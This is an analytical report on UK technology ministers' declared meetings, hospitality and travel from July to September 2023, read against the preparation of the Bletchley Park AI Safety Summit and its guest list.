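# UK technology ministers' declared meetings, July to September 2023, before the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit

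## What the return is and why this quarter matters

Four times a year, UK government departments publish a return, a set of tables listing the outside organisations and people their ministers have met, the hospitality ministers accepted, the gifts they gave or received and the trips they made abroad. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which is responsible for AI policy, published its return for July to September 2023 on 17 January 2024. The return covers the last full quarter before the AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. It is therefore a public record of who had access to DSIT's ministers while the government was preparing the summit, but it gives only a date, a name and a few words on the purpose of each meeting.

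### The rules in 2023

Alex Burghart, then a junior minister at the Cabinet Office, which oversees these returns, told Parliament that governments since 2010 had opened up data so that Parliament, the press and the public could hold public bodies to account. *Government Transparency and Accountability* (Burghart, 2023) lists ministers' meetings among those data. The anti-corruption group Transparency International UK argues that the public needs to see records of meetings promptly because meetings give outside interests an opportunity to lobby. Neither argument assumes impropriety. A minister who makes AI policy has to talk to AI companies, and the tables show which companies, and who else, the minister met.

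The duty to publish comes from the Ministerial Code, the Prime Minister's rulebook for ministers' conduct. Rishi Sunak's government re-issued the Code on 22 December 2022, and that version applied throughout the quarter. According to the text reproduced by UKPOL, an online archive of British political documents, departments must publish details of ministers' external meetings every quarter, including meetings for any purpose with media proprietors, editors and senior executives. An official should attend every discussion of government business. If a minister discusses business without an official present, for example on holiday or at a party, the minister should report anything significant to the department soon afterwards. The Prime Minister is the final judge of whether a minister has broken the Code, and sanctions range from a public apology to the loss of salary or office.

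The Code's paragraph on meetings does not define "external meetings" or "details". The Cabinet Office gave civil servants guidance on preparing the data but had not published it. In answer to a parliamentary question, it described the guidance as internal and meant to help officials collect and collate the entries. Burghart announced in December 2023 that an updated version would be published online, for the first time, and take effect in January 2024, after this quarter had closed.

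The nearest substitute is the version of 2 April 2024. Burghart said the update would clarify and expand the requirements, including stronger descriptions of a meeting's purpose. The basic definitions are probably close to those officials used in 2023, but the stricter demands may well be new.

Under the Cabinet Office's *Ministers' gifts (given and received), travel, hospitality received and meetings* (2024), departments declare any meeting a minister holds in an official capacity with an external organisation or individual. An external organisation is any group, company or organisation outside government, and an external individual is someone who represents only their own interests. Video meetings count, and so do phone calls that replace a formal meeting. In doubtful cases, the department considers whether the minister and the outsider discussed government business or policy, and whether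 the meeting used government resources.

A good deal falls outside the definition:

- Meetings with other departments, public bodies, parliamentarians or foreign governments need no entry unless an outside organisation was also there.
- Tours, speeches, conferences and receptions do not automatically count, though they do if the minister took away views from a substantive discussion.
- Meetings at party conferences are normally political, so departments normally leave them out.
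- Departments also leave out meetings whose disclosure would engage an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act. The exemptions that the guidance lists cover national security, the making of government policy and commercial interests, among other things.

Those exclusions are wide for a summit that brought together foreign governments, security officials and companies. However, DSIT did not apply the rule on speeches strictly in 2023. Its meetings table includes a speech on artificial intelligence at an event in Ripon, though the later guidance would not automatically treat that as a meeting.

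### The four tables

DSIT publishes each table as a separate spreadsheet file. The gifts columns below are the same as those in DSIT (2023) and DSIT (2024), which cover the quarters before and after this one.

| Table | Columns | What the Code required |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | Minister; date; name of organisation or individual; purpose of meeting | External meetings, and all meetings with senior media figures |
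| Hospitality | Minister; date; person or organisation that offered it; type; whether a spouse, relative or friend came too | Hospitality received as a minister |
| Gifts | Minister; date; gift; given or received; who gave or received it; value; what became of a gift received | Gifts worth more than £140 |
| Overseas travel | Minister; start date; end date; destination; purpose; mode of transport; cost of any private jet or RAF plane; number of officials on non-scheduled travel; whether a spouse, relative or friend came at public expense; total cost | All overseas travel |

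A minister with nothing to declare still gets a row, marked "Nil return". In the travel table, DSIT entered nil returns for both people who served as Secretary of State that quarter. A nil return is more useful than a blank because it puts the department on record that there was nothing to declare.

The same event can appear in two tables. For example, George Freeman, one of the department's ministers, had lunch with the Serum Institute, an Indian vaccine maker, on 6 July, and the lunch is listed under both meetings and hospitality. DSIT put Freeman's hospitality entries in the wrong columns, so the table gives "Lunch" as the host and the institute as the type of hospitality. A program that sorts hosts by column will miss this error, though it is obvious to a reader. The meetings table mentions AI by name, but the hospitality and travel tables do not, although Google UK and IBM are both listed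 as hosts of receptions.

### One entry, field by field

The meetings table has the fewest columns of the four. Here is one complete entry from it, as DSIT (2024) published it:

| Minister | Date | Name of organisation or individual | Purpose of meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michelle Donelan | 24/08/2023 | Deepmind | Meeting on AI |

This row shows only that Donelan, the Secretary of State, met somebody from DeepMind on 24 August and that her department described the subject as AI.

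The row names Donelan as the minister at the meeting and lists no one else from the government. Under the Code, an official should have been there, so a note of the conversation may exist. A special adviser (a political appointee who advises a minister) could also have attended without being listed.

The date field gives a day but no time, place or length, so a twenty-minute video call and an afternoon at the company's offices would produce the same entry. The government named Bletchley Park as the summit's venue on the same day, which may suggest a link, but nothing in the row connects the two.

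The name "Deepmind" in the table refers to Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI company. The 2024 guidance tells departments to name the organisation and not its representative, so readers can't tell whether the company sent its chief executive or a public affairs manager. That would be one of the better clues to how important the meeting was. The table also doesn't show who asked for the meeting.

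The stated purpose, "Meeting on AI", adds very little to the company's name, because DeepMind's business is AI. Donelan could have raised the summit, regulation, or the access to its models that DeepMind had already promised to government researchers, and the entry would fit any of these. It would fall short of the 2024 guidance, which asks for the key topics and any area of policy affected.

Entries this sparse were normal. mySociety's *Opening up government ministers' meetings with lobbyists* (2023) observed that departments publish the fact of a meeting but typically few details. People who want more usually make a freedom of information request, a legal request for documents that a public body holds, which the body may refuse or meet only in part. mySociety runs a website for making these requests and offers a ready-written one for each declared meeting, asking for the agenda and the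 list of attendees.

### The five ministers

Five names appear in the return, but two of them held the same post in turn. Chloe Smith became Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology on 28 April 2023 to cover Donelan's maternity leave. According to the UK government's *Ministerial Appointment* (2023), the King approved Donelan's appointment and Smith's departure from government on 20 July, following Donelan's return from leave. Smith's entries therefore end on 19 July. Donelan's begin on 1 August. The handover does not explain the gap between them, but Donelan may have had no outside meetings to declare in those days. Measuring how much access the Secretary of State gave over the quarter requires adding the two sets of entries together.

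The post has overall responsibility for the department. The UK government's *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology (maternity cover)* lists the Online Safety Bill, regulation, economic and national security, the research budget and the Horizon Europe research programme among the post's duties, but the list does not mention AI by name.

Viscount Camrose, a junior minister and member of the House of Lords, had been Minister for AI and Intellectual Property since 7 March 2023. *The Viscount Camrose*, a profile by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes his AI duty as "supporting the delivery" of the government's AI programme in the Lords, which is narrower than his title suggests. He was also responsible for cyber security, intellectual property, mapping and all of the department's business in the Lords. The meetings table lists him as "Jonathan Camrose",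 but the gifts tables for the neighbouring quarters use his family name, "Jonathan Berry", so a search across several returns needs both names.

Paul Scully's entries cover the digital economy: growing technology companies, digital skills, digital inclusion and a bill on competition in digital markets. George Freeman's cover science and research, including life sciences, engineering biology and space. AI was not the usual subject of either minister, but it is relevant to both areas, so a search limited to Donelan's and Camrose's entries would miss some of what the department declared.

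### The summit and the people who prepared it

The UK government announced on 7 June 2023, while Sunak was in Washington, that the UK would host the first major global summit on AI safety. Its *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November*, published on 24 August, gave the dates, venue and aim. Governments, leading AI companies and researchers would consider the risks of AI and how international coordination could reduce them. They would focus especially on "frontier" AI, the government's term that year for general-purpose models that matched or exceeded the most advanced of the day.

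The summit opened twenty-one weeks after Sunak announced it, and the return covers thirteen of those weeks. Ministers had begun talking to the leading companies earlier. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) describes a meeting on 24 May between Sunak, Smith and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A company with no entry between July and September may still have spoken to a minister in May.

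DSIT led on AI policy, but it shared the preparation of the summit with people who were not ministers, including the Prime Minister's Representatives, Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black. Clifford had co-founded the investment firm Entrepreneur First and chaired ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research; Black was a former deputy national security adviser. Their job was to lead talks and negotiations and to build agreement among governments and experts on a shared approach. They therefore handled much of the summit's diplomacy, but a ministers' return does not cover their own meetings.

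The other main body was the Frontier AI Taskforce, the government's AI safety research team, which began with £100 million and later became the AI Safety Institute. It was called the Foundation Model Taskforce until 7 September, when it published its first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). The report set out the team's awkward position in government. The team belonged to DSIT. The department's most senior civil servant, the permanent secretary, answered for the team's spending, and DSIT's ministers were accountable to Parliament for it. But the team's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the Secretary of State. Clifford was vice-chair of its advisory board, alongside the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who were members.

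The Taskforce had its own dealings with the companies. Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had agreed to give its researchers deep access to their models, and it was recruiting people with experience at DeepMind and Microsoft. When Hogarth arrived in June, the whole department employed only one researcher with experience of frontier AI. With so few specialists, it had to learn a good deal from outsiders, which makes it more interesting to know which outsiders its ministers met.

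The meetings table records whom a minister met, when, and, usually in very few words, what the meeting was about. It does not show whether the meeting mattered. To judge that, readers have to compare the entries with other evidence, such as what the government later decided and whom it invited to Bletchley Park.

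## Reading and counting the entries on AI

The meetings table has 90 entries for the quarter, and 19 of them are on AI. An entry counts as being on AI if DSIT used the words "AI" or "artificial intelligence" to describe the meeting's purpose, so the 19 include a roundtable of shipping firms but not a biosecurity meeting with DeepMind.

| Minister | All entries | On AI, July | On AI, August | On AI, September | On AI, total |
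|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chloe Smith | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Michelle Donelan | 19 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Paul Scully | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jonathan Camrose | 19 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| George Freeman | 33 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 90 | 2 | 5 | 12 | 19 |

AI accounts for about a fifth of all the entries and nearly half of Donelan's and Camrose's. Smith had joined Sunak's meeting with the heads of three AI companies in May, but she declared no meeting on AI in her last weeks as Secretary of State.

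Twelve of the 19 entries on AI fall in September, which fits a department preparing for a summit. September was a busy month for other subjects too, but AI's share of all entries still grew, from two of 32 in July to 12 of 52 in September. Camrose's diary changed the most. His 11 entries in July were mostly on intellectual property and cyber security, and only two were on AI, but seven of his eight in September were on AI. Donelan was the only minister to declare any meetings in August, and five of her six were on AI.

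### How the total depends on the rule

Other rules are reasonable, and they give different totals.

| Rule | Total |
|---|---|
| Every entry with AI in its stated purpose | 19 |
| The same, without Donelan's speech and visit on 9 August | 17 |
| One-to-one meetings on AI | 13 or 14 |
| Every entry with AI in its stated purpose, plus the biosecurity meeting | 20 |
| Different organisations in the AI entries | 46 |

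The count of 17 is probably the most useful for seeing who had access to ministers. It excludes two entries, the Ripon speech and an "AI Healthcare Visit" in support of an announcement. Donelan met a journalist during the visit, but neither entry names an outside organisation or person, so neither shows who had access.

The narrowest measure counts only one-to-one meetings, the entries that name a single outside organisation or person. There are 13 for certain. Camrose's discussion of AI on 27 September may be a fourteenth, but it is unclear whom he met because some text copies of the table show no organisation in that row. The copying probably lost the name, because copies of two other tables for the same quarter have similar blanks: one in DSIT (2023), which covers the department's permanent secretary, and one in DBT (2024), which covers ministers at the Department for Business and Trade.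 The row is therefore not good evidence that DSIT left anything out. The original spreadsheet should settle the matter.

Counting organisations gives the largest total, but it is also the most misleading method. The AI entries name 46 different organisations and two individuals, and 20 of those organisations attended a single roundtable on shipping. This count would make ports and shipowners look like the main outside group that ministers met about AI. It also gives a company that had a one-to-one meeting with the Secretary of State the same weight as one of 20 at a roundtable.

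Spotlight on Corruption's *Levelling the playing field Appendices* (2025) deals with part of this problem by separating individual meetings from group ones. The campaign group counted 723 meetings held by DSIT's ministers between April 2023 and June 2024, with 2,489 attendances by outside organisations and individuals. Businesses made up 83% of the attendances. DeepMind had seven individual meetings and seven group meetings with ministers, and the return for July to September 2023 lists one of each. Together, ministers averaged about seven meetings a week in this quarter, compared with 11 over the whole period, largely because they declared so few in August.

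### The companies developing AI models

Three of the companies in the AI entries were building their own large models. Donelan met DeepMind on 24 August and Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, on 29 August. Camrose met Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, on 25 September. All three meetings were one-to-one, and AI was their only stated purpose.

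No entry in the quarter names OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, although its head was at the May meeting. OpenAI may still have had contact with the ministers. On 18 September, for example, Donelan held a "Tech roundtable" on the UK's technology landscape, and DSIT listed none of the guests.

Meta and Microsoft appear in the entries, but for meetings on other subjects. Both attended Donelan's online roundtable on child sexual abuse on 4 September, along with TikTok, Snapchat, the police and children's charities. Meta also met her one-to-one on 13 September about online safety and digital competition, which DSIT called part of its regular engagement with technology companies. Meta was developing AI models at the time, so the conversation may have touched on them, but nothing in the stated purpose justifies counting the meeting as one on AI.

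The stronger candidate for a twentieth entry is the first meeting of the Biosecurity Leadership Council, which Freeman attended on 14 September. The 16 bodies there included DeepMind, drug companies such as GSK and AstraZeneca, and two organisations that study extreme risks, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. DeepMind's work in biology could explain its presence, and so could the risk that AI might help someone make a biological weapon. The meeting belongs in any account of DeepMind's access to ministers, but DSIT gave its purpose only as biosecurity, so adding it to the AI total would mean guessing what people discussed.

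### Darktrace and the other one-to-one meetings

Darktrace, a Cambridge company that sells cyber security software based on machine learning, has more AI entries than any other organisation. Donelan met the company on 19 and 25 September, and Camrose also met it on 25 September. The two ministers may have attended the same meeting that day. If so, the three entries describe two meetings, and every total above that includes them overstates the number of meetings by one.

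Little can be inferred from Darktrace's place at the top. The company was not developing frontier AI, and a cyber security firm has plenty of business with a department responsible for cyber security. But DSIT described all three entries as being about AI, and it did not explain why Donelan saw the company twice in a week.

Camrose's other one-to-one meetings on AI were a mixed group:

- Epsom College, a private school, on 14 July
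- LabGenius, a London company that uses machine learning to design drugs, on 25 July
- the IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, on 12 September
- Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, on 18 September
- the International Council on Environmental Economics and Development on 21 September

None of these was a frontier developer. Most used AI, advised on it or had members whose work it affected. LabGenius was the only AI company among them, and the only one, frontier or not, that Camrose met about AI before September. Some of the discussions could have been about the summit, but they fit just as well with the ordinary work of a minister for AI.

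### The three roundtables

On 29 August, the day she met Anthropic, Donelan also held a "Roundtable on AI" with eight bodies:

- the British Computer Society, the professional body for computing
- Yale University's Digital Ethics Center
- the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation
- the think tank Demos
- the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI
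- the Trades Union Congress, which represents most British unions
- the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society
- the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank on extreme risks

The 29 August roundtable is the entry with the clearest link to the summit, though the evidence for that link comes from outside the return. A UK government news story on the summit's aims reported that Donelan had hosted a roundtable with "a cross-section of civil society groups" the week before, ahead of formal engagement on the summit, and no other entry fits. "Civil society" describes the group loosely, since it included a national research institute and part of an American university, but no AI company was listed.

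The format of the meetings matters more than the label. These eight organisations shared one meeting with the Secretary of State, and none of them had a one-to-one meeting on AI with any of the department's ministers that quarter. DeepMind, Anthropic and Darktrace each met Donelan individually. The table does not give meeting lengths, and a long roundtable can be worth more than a short call, so this is evidence about the form of access and not about influence.

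Camrose's shipping roundtable took place on 11 September, during London International Shipping Week. The guests included Maersk, Carnival UK, Google Cloud, several port associations and researchers from the Turing Institute. DSIT gave its purpose as "To discuss AI". DBT lists what looks like the same event, with almost the same guests, under one of its own ministers, Nusrat Ghani, and gives the purpose as innovation in the maritime sector and UK economic prosperity.

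The two departments seem to have described the same meeting differently, each in terms of its own minister's job. If DSIT had used DBT's description, the AI total would be 18. DBT's entry also corrects a name. DSIT listed "Lloyds", which most readers would take for the bank, but DBT listed Lloyd's Register, which inspects and certifies ships.

Freeman's "AI Roundtable" on 15 September was very probably a session of the Pontignano Conference, an annual meeting between the UK and Italy, rather than preparation for the summit. DSIT's travel table places Freeman in Italy for the conference on 14 and 15 September, and the roundtable's guests included the University of Padua, the Italian defence company Leonardo, the Italian broadband company Open Fiber and a biotechnology foundation in Siena. Pontignano Conference's *2023 Concept* (2023) describes that year's event as the thirty-first, and the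 first since Sunak and the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, signed a cooperation agreement in April. The UK government's *The strength of UK Italy relations*, a speech to the conference, gives the topic as "Adapting to technological change".

### Jade Leung and Adam Beaumont

Donelan held two meetings on AI with people whom DSIT named without an employer.

Donelan met Jade Leung on 28 September. On 30 October, the Frontier AI Taskforce announced that Leung had joined it from OpenAI. This suggests that Donelan was meeting a recruit, or someone the government hoped to recruit, but the entry would look the same if Leung had come to give her own views on AI policy or to speak for OpenAI.

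The way DSIT recorded Leung's name also doesn't show whether Leung was representing OpenAI. Under the 2024 guidance, a name listed alone would suggest that Leung was not there on behalf of a company, but DSIT did not keep to that distinction in 2023. On 4 September it listed Charles Hymas by name alone and described him as a journalist, without mentioning his newspaper. So it would be wrong to count the Leung entry as a meeting with OpenAI or to treat it as proof that OpenAI was absent.

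The identity of "Professor Adam Beaumont", listed in the entry for 20 September, is unclear. The title suggests a university post, but a professor may also run a company or advise the government, and DSIT gave no affiliation to distinguish him from others of the same name. Nothing in the return connects him with the summit or the Taskforce. Saran (2026) reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* that the government has since disbanded DSIT, so anyone who wants to ask about him will also have to find out who now holds the records.

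### Hospitality, travel and gifts

The hospitality table has 19 entries: seven for Scully, five for Smith, four for Freeman, two for Camrose and one for Donelan. The number of AI meetings is also 19, by coincidence. DSIT listed Scully at Google UK's reception on 3 July and Donelan at IBM's on 14 September. DSIT's permanent secretary, Sarah Munby, also declared a Google event held on 3 July, probably the same reception.

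Smith and Scully both attended a dinner on 5 July given by techUK, the technology industry's trade body. DSIT's ministers met techUK 27 times in the fifteen months that Spotlight on Corruption studied, more than any other outside organisation. In this quarter's meetings table, techUK appears under intellectual property, cyber security and the Horizon research programme but not under AI. At a reception or dinner, a company can talk to a minister about subjects that are never recorded in a "purpose" column, though the hospitality table contains no evidence that anyone did.

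Camrose's two entries, by contrast, are for entertainment. Sony Music gave him tickets to see Billy Joel on 7 July, and the US embassy invited him to a screening of *Barbie* on 13 July. He took a relative or friend to both. Sony Music had an obvious interest in intellectual property, one of the two subjects in his job title. The table doesn't list values, so it's unclear whether the tickets were for ordinary seats or much more expensive ones.

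Ministers declared four trips abroad, at a total cost of about £14,600:

| Minister | Dates | Destination | Stated purpose | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| George Freeman | 4–8 July | Mumbai and Pune, India | UK–India science and research, G20 | £7,246.04 |
| Paul Scully | 16–20 August | Bengaluru, India | G20 digital economy ministers' meeting | £6,472 |
| George Freeman | 14–15 September | Pontignano, Italy | Pontignano Conference | £461.65 |
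| Jonathan Camrose | 28–29 September | Copenhagen, Denmark | Quantum conference | £465.28 |

None of the stated purposes mentions the summit. Scully's trip is the most likely to have involved it, since he was meeting ministers responsible for digital policy in the world's largest economies. But ministers do not have to list conversations with foreign governments in the meetings table, and Scully declared no outside meetings for those days.

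The counts here exclude gifts. DSIT entered nil gift returns for all five ministers in the previous quarter, but those returns don't cover July to September.

### Clerical faults

The most serious fault for anyone studying access is the missing guest lists. DSIT named no guests for four roundtables: two of Smith's on engineering biology, and Donelan's on the Online Safety Bill and on the technology landscape. It also named none for its own reception for outside organisations on 14 September, which Scully attended. The hospitality table lists that reception too, but gives the reception itself as the host.

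DSIT was inconsistent in recording meetings that two ministers attended. Freeman's entry for 7 September describes a roundtable on Horizon at Number 10 "with SoS", meaning the Secretary of State, Donelan, but she has no entry for that day, so her 19 entries seem to be at least one short. If the same thing happened with a meeting on AI, a search under the wrong minister would miss it.

The tables do not always agree. The hospitality table lists lunches for Smith with the *Financial Times* and the *Guardian* on 6 July, but neither appears among her meetings. It also records that TAE Technologies, a fusion energy company, gave Freeman breakfast on 20 September, while the meetings table has him meeting the company on 22 September, so either there were two occasions or one date is wrong. The entry for Freeman's trip to India gives Mumbai and Pune as destinations, but his meetings on 7 July include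 two with institutions in Bangalore.

Misspellings are frequent and mostly harmless to a human reader, but they can make searches miss entries. DSIT wrote "Mattillion" for the software company Matillion, "Rothamstead" for the research institute Rothamsted, and "British Computing Society" for the British Computer Society. It also wrote both "DarkTrace" and "Darktrace", so a case-sensitive search would find at most two of that company's three entries. Freeman's swapped hospitality columns cause similar problems.

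DSIT was not unusually careless. DBT dated one of its meetings from the same quarter 8 September 2027.

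## Comparing the meetings with the summit's timetable and guest list

Donelan met DeepMind on the day the government announced Bletchley Park as the summit's venue. She met Anthropic six days before the government published the summit's objectives. The full timetable gives only limited support to the idea that the companies shaped the summit.

| Date (2023) | Public step | DSIT ministers' declared meetings |
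|---|---|---|
| 25 July | Scully describes the summit's purpose to Parliament | Camrose meets LabGenius |
| 24 August | Government announces the venue and dates | Donelan meets DeepMind |
| 29 August | – | Donelan meets Anthropic and holds the civil-society roundtable |
| 4 September | Government publishes five objectives | None on AI |
| 25 September | Government publishes the scope paper | Donelan and Camrose meet Darktrace; Camrose meets Stability AI |
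| 9 October | – | Donelan meets DeepMind and OpenAI |
| 11–12 October | First two official pre-summit events | Donelan attends one, Camrose the other |
| 16 October | Government publishes the programme | None on AI |
| 17 and 25 October | Last two official pre-summit events | Donelan and Camrose attend both |
| 20–30 October | Sunak announces an AI Safety Institute (26 October) | Camrose holds 24 one-to-one meetings on the summit |
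| 30 October | Unions and civil-society groups publish an open letter | Camrose meets Connected by Data, one of its organisers |
| 31 October | Guest list is public | Donelan meets Imperial College London |

### What the order of events suggests

The summit had its theme before Donelan met DeepMind and Anthropic in August, so those meetings can't have given it one. On 25 July, Scully told Parliament that the summit would agree safety measures for "the most significant risks emerging from the newest developments in AI". StreetGuide's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a web copy of the parliamentary record, includes his answer. None of the meetings with frontier developers that DSIT ministers declared for that quarter had taken place by then. The heads of both companies had met Sunak and Smith in May, however, and could have argued for the theme then.

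The objectives are harder to place. On 4 September, the UK government listed five:

- a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and the need for action
- a process for international collaboration on frontier AI safety
- measures that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer
- areas for joint research, such as evaluating what models can do
- a demonstration of how safe AI could do good around the world

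The government said the summit's objectives built on "initial stakeholder consultation and evidence-gathering", but it didn't say whom it had consulted. Only three of DSIT ministers' declared meetings up to then look like plausible parts of that consultation: those with DeepMind and Anthropic, and the civil-society roundtable. It is reasonable to infer that they were part of it, especially the roundtable, which the government linked to the summit. But no objective can be traced to any of them. The third objective concerned what companies should do, so Donelan had a reason to meet DeepMind and Anthropic whether or not they influenced the wording.

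The government's description of the summit's guests changed around the time of one meeting. In July, Scully described them as countries, technology companies and researchers, even though the MP he was answering had asked specifically about consulting civil society. The government gave much the same description on 24 August. By 4 September it had added civil society, and the only relevant meeting declared in between was Donelan's roundtable on 29 August. No other dates come as close to showing that a meeting had an effect, and here civil society gained rather than the companies. However, the government may have already decided to invite civil society and then arranged the roundtable as a first step.

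The scope paper, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), followed three weeks later and named two kinds of risk as the summit's focus. "Misuse" meant people using AI to help them do harm, for example in a biological or cyber attack. "Loss of control" meant advanced systems failing to act in line with human values and intentions. The paper left misinformation, bias and mass automation to other international processes and to each country's own policies. It also limited the event to about 100 participants.

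The government had already raised misuse before the scope paper, using a biosecurity example on 4 September and again on 19 September in a statement to Parliament, the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023). Neither text mentioned loss of control. Ministers declared no meeting on AI with a frontier developer between 4 September and the scope paper, unless one counts Stability AI on the day the paper came out. DeepMind attended the biosecurity meeting on 14 September, but that is a poor explanation for a change about loss of control.

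The declared meetings of those weeks therefore don't explain the addition. Officials may have drafted it much earlier, since the publication date shows only when the government announced it. It could equally have come from the Taskforce or the Prime Minister's Representatives, and the return doesn't cover their talks with companies.

### Why the summit appears only in October

No entry from July to September mentions the summit. The next return, DSIT (2024), covers October to December, and 34 of its October entries give the AI Safety Summit as their purpose. Camrose has 27 of them and Donelan has seven. One of Donelan's was a speech at the AI Fringe, a series of public events held in London the week of the summit, so 33 is a better count of meetings.

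DSIT listed Camrose as "Jonathan Berry" in the October to December return. A search for "Jonathan Camrose" therefore finds seven entries on AI in September and none in October, although he held more meetings about AI that month than any other minister.

The jump from zero to 34 has two possible explanations. Ministers may have left most of their summit meetings until October, or DSIT may have begun to describe the same sort of meeting more fully. The rule used for the earlier quarter helps to distinguish between these explanations because it counts every entry with AI in its stated purpose, whether or not DSIT mentioned the summit.

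| Minister | On AI, September | On AI, October | Of which name the summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michelle Donelan | 4 | 15 | 7 |
| Jonathan Camrose (Berry) | 7 | 31 | 27 |
| George Freeman | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Paul Scully | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 50 | 34 |

Fuller labelling alone can't explain a rise from 12 entries on AI to 50, so most of the increase must be real. It ended with the summit, and Camrose declared only two meetings on AI in November and December combined. The timing also fits Clifford's evidence to MPs on 8 November, recorded in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). He said he had arrived in the department ten weeks earlier, around the end of August, so the team had little time to arrange summit meetings before September.

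DSIT labelled summit-related events inconsistently, even within October. Camrose and Donelan both attended techUK's event on 17 October, but Camrose's entry gives the purpose as the AI Safety Summit, while Donelan's lists a roundtable on "frontier AI safety". For the Royal Society's event on 25 October, Camrose's entry again names the summit and Donelan's lists an "AI workshop". Donelan's visit to the Turing Institute on 11 October was also one of the four official pre-summit events, but her entry gives the purpose only as discussing AI.

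The entries for her roundtables with venture capital firms and think tanks on 25 October also do not mention the summit, but the UK government counted roundtables with both groups in its summary of pre-summit engagement. Adding these five entries to the 34 gives 39 that can be tied to the summit with some confidence.

The absence of the word "summit" from the July to September return is only weak evidence that ministers weren't discussing it. They are known to have discussed it at the civil-society roundtable, for example. The scope paper also said that Donelan "continues to have bilateral engagements" to inform the programme, which suggests that at least some of her one-to-one meetings in August and September were about the summit. The paper doesn't identify those meetings, but DeepMind and Anthropic are the obvious guesses, and Darktrace is a possible one.

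OpenAI had no entry from July to September but, according to the October entries, met Donelan about the summit on 9 October, the same day as DeepMind. The objectives and the scope paper were already public, but the programme was not published until a week later.

Camrose's 24 one-to-one meetings on the summit came later still, between 20 and 30 October, after the government had published the programme. They were too late to shape the published agenda, but they could have influenced what people said at Bletchley Park. Twenty were with companies. The other four were with the consumer group Which?, the campaign group Connected by Data, UKBlackTech and an individual, Natalie Byrom. Three of those four took place on 30 October, two days before the summit opened.

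### Matching the meetings with the guest list

By 31 October, the UK government had published a list of confirmed attendees, made up of 27 governments, seven multilateral organisations, 40 companies and related bodies, and 46 organisations from academia and civil society. These total 120, for an event of "around 100 participants", so either the summit exceeded that number or some of those listed shared a place.

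Ten of the 46 organisations in the July to September entries on AI are on the list, if Google Cloud counts as Google.

| Meeting, July to September | On the guest list | Not on the guest list |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one meetings on AI | Anthropic, Darktrace, DeepMind, Stability AI | Boston Consulting Group, Epsom College, IAPP, International Council on Environmental Economics and Development, LabGenius |
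| Donelan's civil-society roundtable | Ada Lovelace Institute, Alan Turing Institute, Centre for the Governance of AI, Centre for Long-Term Resilience | British Computer Society, Demos, Trades Union Congress, Yale's Digital Ethics Center |
| Camrose's shipping roundtable | Alan Turing Institute, Google, Responsible AI UK | 17 others |
| Freeman's AI roundtable | None | All ten |

All three companies in those entries that were building their own large models were invited to the summit. They would probably have been invited without the meetings. A summit on frontier AI held in Britain would have been odd without DeepMind, whoever its staff had met in August. Prominent companies tend to get both meetings with the Secretary of State and invitations to such events, so the overlap could exist even if the invitations were not a reward for access.

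The civil-society roundtable is a better test because all eight organisations had the same meeting with the same minister. Four were on the guest list, and all of them specialise in AI, data or extreme risks. The other four include a union body, a professional association and a think tank with a much wider range of interests. Eight cases are too few to prove much, but expertise in the summit's subject seems to explain the split better than access to the minister does.

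Of the 86 companies, universities and other non-governmental bodies on the guest list, 76 are not named in any of that quarter's entries on AI. They include OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta. In October, when DSIT did label meetings as being about the summit, only eight of Camrose's 24 one-to-one meetings were with organisations on the list: Salesforce, xAI, Aleph Alpha, Adept, Helsing, Mistral, Palantir and Sony. Many of the other 16 were with smaller AI firms. Some of these meetings may have been offered instead of an invitation.

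The invitation may also have come first, since a minister might well meet a company because it had already agreed to attend. Checking this would require the invitation dates, which the government hasn't supplied. Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) shows that when an MP asked for the invitation and attendance lists in November, the minister offered only the published list of organisations. In January 2024 the government said that this list recorded those who had confirmed beforehand, and that a more detailed one would follow, according to StreetGuide's *AI Safety Summit* (2024). An organisation missing from the list may therefore have turned down an invitation.

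Clifford explained one part of the selection to MPs. He said the second day had a separate invitation list that included nine AI developers. Seven had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. The organisers added Mistral, a French company, because it represented developers who release their models openly, and they also invited xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Camrose met Mistral and xAI in the last two weeks of October, but Clifford did not tell MPs that developers had to meet a British minister to be invited.

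### The open letter and the government's reply

On 30 October, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Sunak calling the summit "a missed opportunity". The Trades Union Congress (TUC) organised the letter with Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights. Signatories included Amnesty International, Liberty and union federations from the United States and Europe.

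The letter's signatories complained that the summit had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI, and that it was "overly focused on speculation" about existential risks from systems built by the companies that wanted to shape the rules. They wanted attention to harms that were already happening, such as an algorithm firing someone or unfairly profiling a loan applicant because of their postcode.

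Two of the letter's three organisers had met a DSIT minister about AI. The TUC attended Donelan's roundtable in August, and Connected by Data met Camrose on the day the letter was published, though it is unclear whether they met before or after publication. These meetings don't refute the letter's complaint, which was about seats at the summit and influence over its agenda, but they show why counting meetings is a poor way to measure either.

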